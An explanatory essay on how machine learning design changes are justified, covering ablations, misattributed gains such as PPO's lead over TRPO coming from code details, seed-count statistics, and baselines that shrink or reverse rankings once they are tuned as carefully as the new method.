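# What justifies a machine learning design change: ablation evidence and explanatory stories

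## The critique of machine learning papers and the three claims behind a design change

In machine learning, a design change is a change to how a model is trained that someone proposes as an improvement, such as a new layer, a different learning rule or a better data filter. People who propose one usually report a better score and offer a story about why the change works. The score and the story need different evidence. Since 2017, several researchers in the field have publicly complained that papers often provide evidence for the score but leave the story untested.

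### Training runs, baselines and ablations

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run starts from random weights. The program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The optimizer is the rule that determines these shifts. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before the run, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each shift is. Data, code, optimizer, hyperparameters and architecture (the layout of the network) make up the training recipe.

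The final loss also depends on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. A number called the random seed fixes both, so changing only the seed changes the final loss.

In an invented example, an engineer trains a small language model to predict the next word of a text. Over ten seeds, the existing recipe, the baseline, ends at an average loss of 3.30 on text held back from training, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The engineer then adds a layer that smooths the signals passing between two parts of the network. Because the network now seems to tolerate larger steps, the engineer also doubles the learning rate. Ten runs of the new recipe average a loss of 3.20.

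The improvement is real, at five times the spread between seeds, but the engineer changed two things at once. An ablation removes or disables one part of a recipe to see what that part contributed. Here the engineer would take out the smoothing layer, keep the doubled learning rate and train again. If there were five new parts, the engineer could remove each in turn while keeping the other four, which is called a leave-one-out ablation.

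### Speculation, and gains without a source

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), written for a debates workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, criticizes papers that skip this step, among others. It describes four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify where gains come from, using mathematics to impress or obscure, and choosing words whose connotations nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt took examples from their own papers and otherwise preferred the work of established researchers, to spare students who could not easily answer back.

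They think intuition belongs in papers. In their view, a guess does harm when it is written in the same voice as a finding, because readers then take it as authoritative and cite it. Their main example is internal covariate shift, which the inventors of batch normalization gave as the reason for its success and other researchers repeated as fact. Another example is Steinhardt's own claim that high-dimensional data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, which he made without running an experiment to measure the effect of dimensionality. As a better model, they cite the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. The paper speculates at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section headed "Motivation", where readers won't mistake it for a result.

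Finding the source of a gain takes more work. Lipton and Steinhardt describe papers that propose many tweaks together, report one improved score and include no proper ablation. Sometimes only one tweak is responsible, but readers believe they need all of them, and the researchers appear to have done more work than a careful team when they have done less. The gain may also come from something other than the proposed tweaks, such as data preprocessing or hyperparameter choices. Melis and colleagues, for instance, traced a series of published gains in language modelling to better tuning.

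Why would capable people write this way? Lipton and Steinhardt offer several reasons and, following their own advice, label them as speculation:

- Rapid progress has bred an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments", so authors with a good number feel free to attach an unsupported story to it and to omit the experiments that would disentangle the causes.
- Reviewers typically see a conference paper once. If they reject it, nobody guarantees that the next version will be any better, and they may decide that accepting a flawed paper is the best option open to them.
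- The field has grown so fast since about 2012 that experienced reviewers are scarce, and inexperienced ones are more likely to demand a novel architecture.
- Journalists and investors reward a striking description, and some investors have funded startups on the strength of a single paper.

They present no measurements to support any of this. The point about novelty is the most persuasive because it would explain the direction of the errors as well as their number. An author who found a better learning rate while testing a new layer has a strong incentive to write the paper about the layer, because the layer is new.

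They advise authors to run ablations, error analyses and robustness checks (repeating the experiment with other hyperparameters or other data), and to ask whether they would rely on each explanation themselves to make a prediction or get a system working. They also caution that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method" and can require more computation than a team has. It is unnecessary when another kind of study provides the insight, such as sorting a model's mistakes by type to see what it cannot do.

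Ablation can also fall short when components are redundant. Suppose two components each steady the training, and either alone would be enough. Removing either one leaves the loss unchanged, so a leave-one-out ablation credits neither, yet removing both eliminates the whole gain. A factorial comparison, which runs every combination of the changes, would expose the overlap, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Ten components require 1,024 runs with one seed per combination. Even the full set of runs would show only which components matter, not why they do.

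Lipton and Steinhardt also report the best argument against their standards. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition proposed multiple techniques without ablations, and later work found several of them unnecessary. But the results were so strong, and the experiments took so much computation, that the community was perhaps better off not waiting for ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this argument but add that in many cases meeting the standards takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. That seems right but incomplete. A very large gain can be accepted before anyone knows which parts produced it, but other people then spend some years copying parts they do not need.

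### Alchemy, engineering and the winner's curse

The dispute had already become public seven months before their paper, in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a "test of time" award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and told the audience that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Within days, Rahimi and his co-author, Benjamin Recht (2017), explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by "rigor" they mostly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run to explain a complex system. Many listeners had thought they were demanding more theory. They also called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

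They point out that practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual optimizers can train it. A new optimizer may then lower the training error faster but give worse results on fresh data, because people selected the architecture to suit the old ones. Comparing two optimizers on that architecture therefore partly reflects how it was tuned.

The addendum also corrects one of the talk's three examples of how unstable training by gradient descent (the step-by-step lowering of the loss) can be. After the talk, a colleague found that a change in a rounding procedure had turned one setting of the optimizer Adam from 0.999 into 1, an invalid value that made the program divide by zero. The mistake shows how difficult careful explanation is, since the two people urging their field to practice it had themselves blamed an algorithm for a software bug.

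Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have "almost always preceded" the theory of them, citing the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He thought it dangerous to demand theory first, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, when nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light. He took a similar view in Quanta Magazine (2021), where he described the state of AI research as a necessary adolescent phase with precedents in the history of science.

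The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun defends using a method before anyone can explain it, and Rahimi and Recht say outright that they do not want less invention. James Watt did not need thermodynamics to show that his engine worked. If he had also published a mistaken theory of heat, the engine's success would not have been evidence for the theory, and the argument from engineering history is consistent with this.

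Rahimi returned to the subject in 2018 in *Winner's Curse?*, a short position paper with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko. They argued that empirical rigor had not kept pace with empirical progress, and gave examples where they thought this had slowed the field. They also looked at the incentives. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, quotes their reminder that "the goal of science is not wins, but knowledge".

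The title borrows a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Picking the best of many experiments can lead to a similar overestimate. If the engineer in the example tried twenty useless edits, ran each one once and kept the best, the winning run would on average have a loss of about 3.26 against the baseline's 3.30, because the lowest of twenty such draws is on average nearly two standard deviations below the mean. Habitually reporting the best run produces this selection effect even when no one is dishonest.

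### Gain, attribution and mechanism

Woods observes that a paper reporting a win on a benchmark (a shared test with a common score) also implies that its innovation accounts for the difference and would probably help on similar tasks. Much of the argument since 2017 is easier to follow if the reader splits the case for a design change into three claims. The gain claim is that the changed recipe does better than the baseline. The attribution claim is that a named part of the change produced the gain. The mechanism claim is about why that part produces it.

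The engineer with the smoothing layer makes all three claims: the new recipe reaches a lower loss, the layer causes the reduction, and the layer works because smoother signals are easier for the rest of the network to learn from. Here are two ways a factorial comparison might turn out, again with invented average losses.

| Recipe | If the learning rate did the work | If the layer did the work |
|---|---|---|
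| Baseline | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| New layer, old learning rate | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| No new layer, doubled learning rate | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| New layer, doubled learning rate | 3.20 | 3.20 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in both cases, and a paper that compares only the finished recipe with the baseline reports only those two rows. Such a paper can fully establish the gain claim and still give no reason to credit the layer rather than the learning rate. If the learning rate caused the improvement, the gain claim is true but the attribution claim is false. This is a misattributed gain, a real improvement credited to the wrong part. Equal tuning, which means putting as much effort into choosing hyperparameters for the baseline as for the new method, would have revealed the error, because the old recipe's learning rate would have been doubled too.

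In the ICML paper *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) points out that a single score is inconclusive when several changes push it in opposite directions. A helpful layer and a harmful setting can cancel out, so an engineer who sees no gain discards both.

Suppose the layer did cause the improvement, so that the gain claim and the attribution claim are both true. The engineer measures the signals and finds that they are smoother. This shows that the layer smooths the signals, but not that smoothing lowers the loss, which is the mechanism claim. A sharper test would replace the layer with one of the same size that does no smoothing. If the loss stays at 3.20, the extra weights are the more likely reason for the gain and the smoothing is a by-product, which would make the mechanism claim false even though everything else the engineer said is true.

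Rerunning the original code would not reveal the error. *Position* (2025), which proposes that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, describes such cases, where the results are reproducible and technically correct but the narrative around them is misleading or wrong.

The gain claim is enough for someone who only wants a lower loss on this one model. The attribution claim matters to people who want to drop the useless parts or reuse the useful one in another recipe. The mechanism claim matters most for guessing where the change will fail. If the layer helps by smoothing signals, it should do little in a network whose signals are already smooth. If it helps by adding weights, smoothness should make no difference, and a plain wider network might do as well.

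These distinctions have become more pressing because research agents now try hundreds of design changes. These agents are AI systems that edit code, run experiments and report on them with little or no human help. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 improvements. Agents also write the reasons given for the changes. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) presents a system in which agents choose a winning program before they devise the ablations and analyses on which a paper's claims are based.

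## PPO and TRPO: gains that came from unreported code details

One of the best-documented cases of a gain credited to the wrong change comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The usual test is to control a simulated robot. At each time step, the program receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, chooses how hard to drive each joint, and gets a numerical reward, which is higher if, for example, the robot has moved forward. The policy is the neural network that turns the joint readings into probabilities for the possible actions. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a few thousand steps and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed the action than usually follows from that situation. They then adjust the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and other actions less probable,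 discard the data, and repeat the process with the new policy.

### Trust regions and the clipped objective

The advantage estimates hold only for policies similar to the one that collected the data. If an update changes the policy too much, the robot may start falling over, and the next batch of data will then consist mostly of falls. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced an algorithm, known as TRPO, that limits the size of each update. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. TRPO solves this problem:

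maximize the average of r × A, subject to average KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the trust region. Ideally the constraint would hold in every situation the robot could meet, but as a practical approximation, TRPO constrains only the average divergence across situations.

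Solving a constrained problem takes complicated code and extra computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, which drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

maximize the average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. Raising that to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not, because r has passed 1.2. Similarly, lowering the probability of a bad action from 10% improves the objective only until it reaches 8%. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so clipping does not limit the penalty for changes in the wrong direction. If an update makes the good action less likely, for example, the objective keeps falling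 however far r drops.

PPO beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the simulated robot tasks that Schulman and colleagues tried. They also ablated the clip, using three seeds on each of seven tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO scored 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it. Replacing the clip with a penalty on KL divergence gave 0.74 at best. The clip became the standard explanation for PPO's lead. The gain claim was that PPO earns more reward than TRPO, the attribution claim was that the clip is responsible, and the mechanism claim was that the clip works by keeping each new policy close to the old one.

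### Nine details in the code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code, which OpenAI had released in a collection called Baselines. They found nine features that the PPO paper mentioned barely or not at all, and that the TRPO code used for comparison lacked. They called these code-level optimizations:

- Value clipping. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict future reward, and the code limits how far each prediction can move in one update.
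- Reward scaling, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards.
- Orthogonal initialization, a particular way of choosing the starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing, which lowers the learning rate as training goes on (in some tasks only).
- Reward clipping, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10.
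- Observation normalization, which shifts and rescales the robot's readings to have mean zero and variance one.
- Observation clipping, usually to between −10 and 10.
- Hyperbolic tangent functions between the layers of both networks.
- Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update whose overall gradient is too large.

None of these details depends on PPO. A programmer could add nearly all of them to TRPO or any other policy-gradient method in an afternoon.

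Engstrom and colleagues first ran PPO on two tasks with all 16 combinations of the first four details, using five seeds and a search over learning rates for each combination. They lacked the computing power to test every combination of all nine. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each made a large difference, unlike value clipping, and PPO needed all three to reach its best scores.

### PPO and TRPO with and without the details

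The main experiment was a factorial comparison of PPO and TRPO, each run with and without the code details, on three tasks: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Each average comes from at least 80 training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row shows results for a version of PPO without the clip.

| Recipe | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
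| PPO with details | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO without details | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO with details | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |
| TRPO without details | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| PPO with details, no clip | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |

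An ordinary comparison would test PPO with its code details against TRPO without them. PPO wins that comparison on all three tasks, by 501, 470 and 220 points. The other two combinations, PPO without the details and TRPO with them, make it possible to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the details.

On Humanoid, the details add 132 points to PPO (806 − 674) and 444 to TRPO (1030 − 586). The main effect of the details is the average of the two, 288. Switching from TRPO to PPO adds 88 points without the details and costs 224 with them, so its main effect is −68. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the details, 132 − 444 = −312, which means that the details help PPO far less than they help TRPO. Treating the four averages as independent gives this figure a margin of about 60 either way, so it is not an accident of the seeds. The same arithmetic for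 all three tasks gives:

| Task | PPO's lead in the ordinary comparison | Main effect of the details | Main effect of choosing PPO | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 408 | 93 | 298 |
| Hopper | 470 | 397 | 73 | −52 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 288 | −68 | −312 |

PPO's lead over TRPO is the sum of the two main effects. The code details account for just over 80% of that lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and on Humanoid their effect is larger than the entire lead. The claim about what caused PPO's lead is therefore wrong as people usually stated it.

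Engstrom and colleagues go further and say that, with the details held fixed, the choice of algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly, but their results don't quite support that. With the details included, PPO does better on Walker2d and TRPO does better on Humanoid, and the intervals do not overlap on either task. The choice therefore seems to matter, though which algorithm does better depends on the task. The tuning was also slightly unequal, because they used OpenAI's settings of the details for PPO, while for TRPO they searched over which details to use and how, and added a schedule for the KL limit. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from that larger search.

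### PPO without the clip

Removing the clip lowers PPO's score by about 425 points on Walker2d and 140 on Hopper, but doesn't lower it on Humanoid. Only the Walker2d drop is clearly larger than the noise. PPO with the details and no clip also scores higher on every task than PPO with the clip and no details, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. This comparison, too, somewhat favors the version without the clip, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the combination of details that worked best for that version.

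Removing the clip was disastrous in the original ablation, partly because one task, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, dragged the average score below zero. But tuning probably explains more of the difference between that result and the one from Engstrom and colleagues. Schulman and colleagues removed the clip and kept the same learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues searched again, and the learning rates they chose for the clipless policy were five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. The clip discourages large policy steps, so it is less necessary when the steps are already small. Both results can be correct, because the clip can be essential in a recipe tuned around it and matter much less after retuning. A leave-one-out ablation without retuning cannot show whether a component would still be essential after retuning.

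The formula also raises a problem for the mechanism claim. At the start of each update, the new policy equals the old one, so every r is 1 and the clip has no effect. The first step is therefore the same as it would be without the clip, and its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If that step pushes r past 1.2 for some action, that action stops contributing to the gradient, but nothing pulls r back. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) add in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* that r can then drift even further, because the other actions in the batch keep changing the shared weights.

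Engstrom and colleagues' measurements on Humanoid agree with this. The largest values of r regularly exceeded the clip's limit, with or without the code details. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed below 0.07, the limit used for TRPO. But with the details it rose until about halfway through training and then fell, while without them it kept rising. The clip was the same in both cases, so something in the details affected the trust region. Annealing is an obvious candidate because it shortens the steps late in training, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

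Trust-region reasoning has survived all this. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns language models, still starts from TRPO's theoretical guarantee.

### A second comparison, in which TRPO wins

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that PPO as released beat TRPO as released. Tomar and colleagues disputed even that. They ran PPO and TRPO as baselines for a new method of their own, on six tasks with five seeds and ten million time steps per run. They compared bare versions, which had none of the code details, with full versions that added value clipping, reward and observation normalization, orthogonal initialization, annealing and generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short-range and long-range estimates of the advantage to reduce noise.

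| Task | TRPO, bare | PPO, bare | TRPO, full | PPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2382 | 1281 | 1979 | 2051 |
| Walker2d | 2454 | 424 | 4473 | 1490 |
| HalfCheetah | 1726 | 617 | 3751 | 2041 |
| Ant | 1716 | −40 | 4682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4414 | 529 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

Tomar and colleagues conclude that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO, both with and without the code details. That is nearly right, but the bare versions tie on Humanoid, and full PPO is slightly ahead on Hopper, well within the noise. Some of the other gaps are very large. The effect of the additions also depends heavily on the algorithm. On Humanoid, the details and GAE together add 3,965 points to TRPO and 81 to PPO.

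Tomar and colleagues present this as reinforcing Engstrom's findings, and it does support the finding that the details are important. But Engstrom's PPO scored 3,292 on Walker2d and theirs scored 1,490, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Several differences between the experiments could explain it.

The evidence is most direct for training length. The original PPO experiments on these robots stopped at one million steps. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Tomar and colleagues found that PPO and TRPO were about even at that point, with about 1,000 points each. With further training, TRPO rose to 4,682 and PPO fell to 59.

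The studies also differed in tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for good settings for each algorithm on each task, while Tomar and colleagues used one group of PPO settings for all six tasks. They took these settings from the original paper by Schulman and colleagues, who had used them for runs a tenth as long. Settings that keep training stable for one million steps may not do so for ten million, and the collapse on Ant is consistent with that.

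The two groups also removed different details from PPO, since Engstrom's stripped-down version kept GAE and Tomar's did not. Tomar and colleagues single out GAE as especially important to PPO's performance, so its absence may explain much of the gap on Walker2d, where their version scored 424 points and Engstrom's scored 2,735. The difference in the number of runs, five against at least 80, could explain the reversal on Hopper but not on Ant.

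Retuning Engstrom's four recipes and running each for ten million steps would distinguish between most of these explanations. On current evidence, whether PPO beats TRPO depends on the code, settings and training length.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had already shown how much the code alone can matter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. The original code averaged 1,939 points, the rllab library 834, and OpenAI's Baselines 205. PPO averaged 2,201, so its lead over TRPO was about 260 points or about 2,000, depending on which of these two TRPO implementations it was compared with, the original or Baselines. The 260-point lead is smaller than the standard error of PPO's own score. Schulman and colleagues had used the Baselines implementation of TRPO in the PPO paper.

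### A quarter of a million policies

Both factorial comparisons vary a handful of choices around one or two recipes. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tried to cover the whole space of choices. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 policies on five robot tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture or normalization, and randomized one group at a time while keeping the rest at settings known to work. Randomizing every choice at once had produced policies that barely learned, and varying one choice at a time would have missed interactions. They varied the learning rate in every experiment because it interacts with so many other choices. For each value of a choice, they then measured how well the best 5% of policies performed.

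Only some of the nine details helped. Observation normalization was crucial on every task but Hopper. Annealing brought very small gains, except on Ant, where it added 15%. Gradient clipping helped a little. Value clipping made performance worse at every setting tested, so the standard PPO code contained a harmful component that people who copied the whole implementation had no reason to question.

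Andrychowicz and colleagues were most surprised by how much the policy's starting point affected training, a detail papers rarely mention. Training goes much better if the untrained policy chooses small actions centered on zero, whatever the robot's readings. Shrinking the last layer's starting weights has this effect, and that change alone raised scores on Humanoid by 66%. The researchers recommend making those weights 100 times smaller.

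Their results support the clip more than Engstrom's do. They compared six training objectives, not including TRPO, in the same program. PPO's clipped objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. Two objectives that do nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worst on all five tasks, and one of them, V-trace, is mathematically close to PPO with the clip removed.

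This is in tension with Engstrom's finding that PPO does nearly as well without a clip. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged reward over all of training, which favors fast learners, and Engstrom's clipless policies used very low learning rates. The fixed settings in Andrychowicz's study also stayed close to the PPO defaults. That could favor PPO's objective, much as Rahimi and Recht pointed out that an architecture can favor the optimizer people tuned it for. But PPO's lead held on Humanoid and Ant, which were not used to choose those defaults. The clip probably helps, especially with learning speed, but it was not the main reason for PPO's lead over TRPO.

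### How many runs make a result

All of these comparisons use averages over random seeds, and reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to the seed because a policy that does badly early in training goes on to collect worse data. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were far enough apart to be mistaken for those of two different algorithms, and a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave a p-value of 0.0016.

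That p-value should not be taken too literally, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger difference than others. The warning about small samples still holds. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper. Some papers reported only their best few runs, which adds a selection effect to the noise.

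Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows only two or three hours of play per game. They then drew small groups of runs at random to measure how much a reported score could vary by chance. The median score across games, the usual summary on this benchmark, needed closer to 50 or 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were enough. Few groups have the computing power for that. Even five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

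Differences in scoring distorted comparisons as much as noise did. The published score for the algorithm CURL was the best reached during training, while other groups reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues measured DER, an older algorithm, by its best score too, it far exceeded CURL's published result. On a popular set of robot tasks, most algorithms did not reliably outrank the ones their developers claimed to have improved on, and Agarwal and colleagues judged many of the reported gains spurious.

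Agarwal and colleagues recommend three practices that work with as few as three to ten runs per task. The first is to report a confidence interval, computed by resampling the runs within each task, instead of only an average. The second is to summarize scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that one outlier cannot dominate. The third is to plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score. Their software library, rliable, does all three.

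Reporting has changed in the several years since these studies. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resampled interval around the interquartile mean as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field, but they think it misses how much individual runs vary. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add runs, however erratic the algorithm is. When Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 robot tasks, about 30% of the runs on one of them, swinging up a pendulum, failed outright. A narrow interval around the average would not reveal these failures, so they propose also reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs.

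Some researchers have also become more careful about attribution. Tanaka and Mahmood tested two ways of normalizing the signals inside the networks, separately and together, on PPO and a rival algorithm, SAC. This factorial comparison used 100 seeds per cell. Normalization made PPO's results more consistent from run to run but did little for SAC. The two researchers limit their conclusion to the default settings because they did not retune either algorithm after adding normalization.

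## Language models and optimizers: gains that shrink when baselines are tuned equally

PPO's lead over TRPO came largely from code details that only PPO had. A comparison can also be unfair when both methods use the same code, if only one has had its hyperparameters tuned. People who invent a method adjust its settings over many runs, but they often copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. Part of the gain they report then comes from the extra tuning. Researchers who repeat such comparisons with equal tuning have usually found a smaller gain, and sometimes none.

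### An old language model, retuned

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) gave an early demonstration that gains can shrink when baselines are tuned equally. Language models at the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design, the LSTM, dated from 1997. Two newer designs had beaten it: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated architecture search.

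Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and the same limit on the number of weights. The tuner uses the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next ones. It searched over six hyperparameters, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, and a seventh for LSTMs with more than one layer. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

The scores below are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are collections of text. The retuned models had 24 million weights, and the earlier ones had 24 to 28 million.

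| Architecture | Penn Treebank, published earlier | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first as its perplexity on Penn Treebank fell by almost 11 points, while the RHN and NAS models improved by three or four. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it during development, and the inventors of NAS had run their own systematic search. Good settings also depended on the dataset. An LSTM tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, ten points worse than an LSTM tuned for that dataset.

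The best of 1,500 trials may have scored well partly by luck, so Melis and colleagues retrained the winners with new seeds. The winning scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The researchers judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable, and the LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is only slightly larger. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the largest LSTM and RHN tied. There is therefore stronger evidence that the newer designs didn't beat the LSTM than that the LSTM was best.

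### Modifications in another codebase

After the Transformer replaced recurrent networks, researchers proposed many improvements to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in the code of Google's T5 model and compared each with a baseline of 223 million weights. Most did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes such as a different activation function, changes that added weights or computation, or changes first developed in the same codebase.

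Unlike Melis and colleagues, Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from switching a few variants to another optimizer, so a modification that needed different settings would have looked worse than it was. They checked this for one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Trying 25 configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.18.

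Narang and colleagues defend keeping hyperparameters fixed by arguing that a useful improvement should not depend much on them. They add that if the fixed values were the problem, more of the modifications should have happened to work well with those settings. Their standard is reasonable for a change that people want to add to an existing training setup without retuning. But testing with fixed settings does not show how well each modification performs at its best, which Melis and colleagues tried to measure.

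*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) updates the original study with larger models and 20 changes proposed since then, and it reaches much the same result. Only two of the changes passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion weights, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion on all three seeds.

### AdamW and Muon

The current dispute concerns optimizers for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. AdamW has been the standard choice for nearly a decade. For each weight w it keeps a running average m of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and a running average v of the squared gradient. Each step is:

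w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero with a strength set by λ. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, so a weight whose gradients are usually large does not take proportionally large steps.

AdamW treats a layer as a list of separate numbers, although the weights of most layers form a matrix. Muon, introduced in 2024, uses that structure. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon's basic step, leaving aside a scale factor, is:

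W ← W − η × UVᵀ

UVᵀ keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so a few directions cannot dominate the rest. A short series of matrix multiplications approximates it. Most current versions also add weight decay and use AdamW for some parts of the network, such as the table that turns words into numbers.

### Ten rivals and a tuned AdamW

Developers of new optimizers had mostly claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them had used a poorly tuned AdamW as the baseline. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, including a learning rate that was far from the best for a model of about 100 million weights. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

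They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately. Starting from settings like those in each optimizer's own paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, they repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. For six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted. They then fitted a formula to the results and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights.

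Wen and colleagues measured speed-up in training data. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. None of the ten optimizers exceeded 1.4. Muon and other matrix-based methods averaged about 1.3 for models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better results on ten standard tests, with an average of 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, was introduced in one of the few earlier papers with a separately tuned baseline. The speed-up claimed there, 1.4, was the closest of all the published claims to what Wen and colleagues measured.

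Diffusion models show a similar pattern. On two of the four tasks in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no alternative optimizer beat an equally tuned AdamW. The gains on a third were tiny, but Muon had a clear lead on the fourth, a text task.

### How a comparison can reverse a ranking

Comparing two methods at the same settings is often unfair, because different methods need different settings. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate for further training of an existing model was about a third of AdamW's, so reusing AdamW's tuned rate would have understated Muon's performance.

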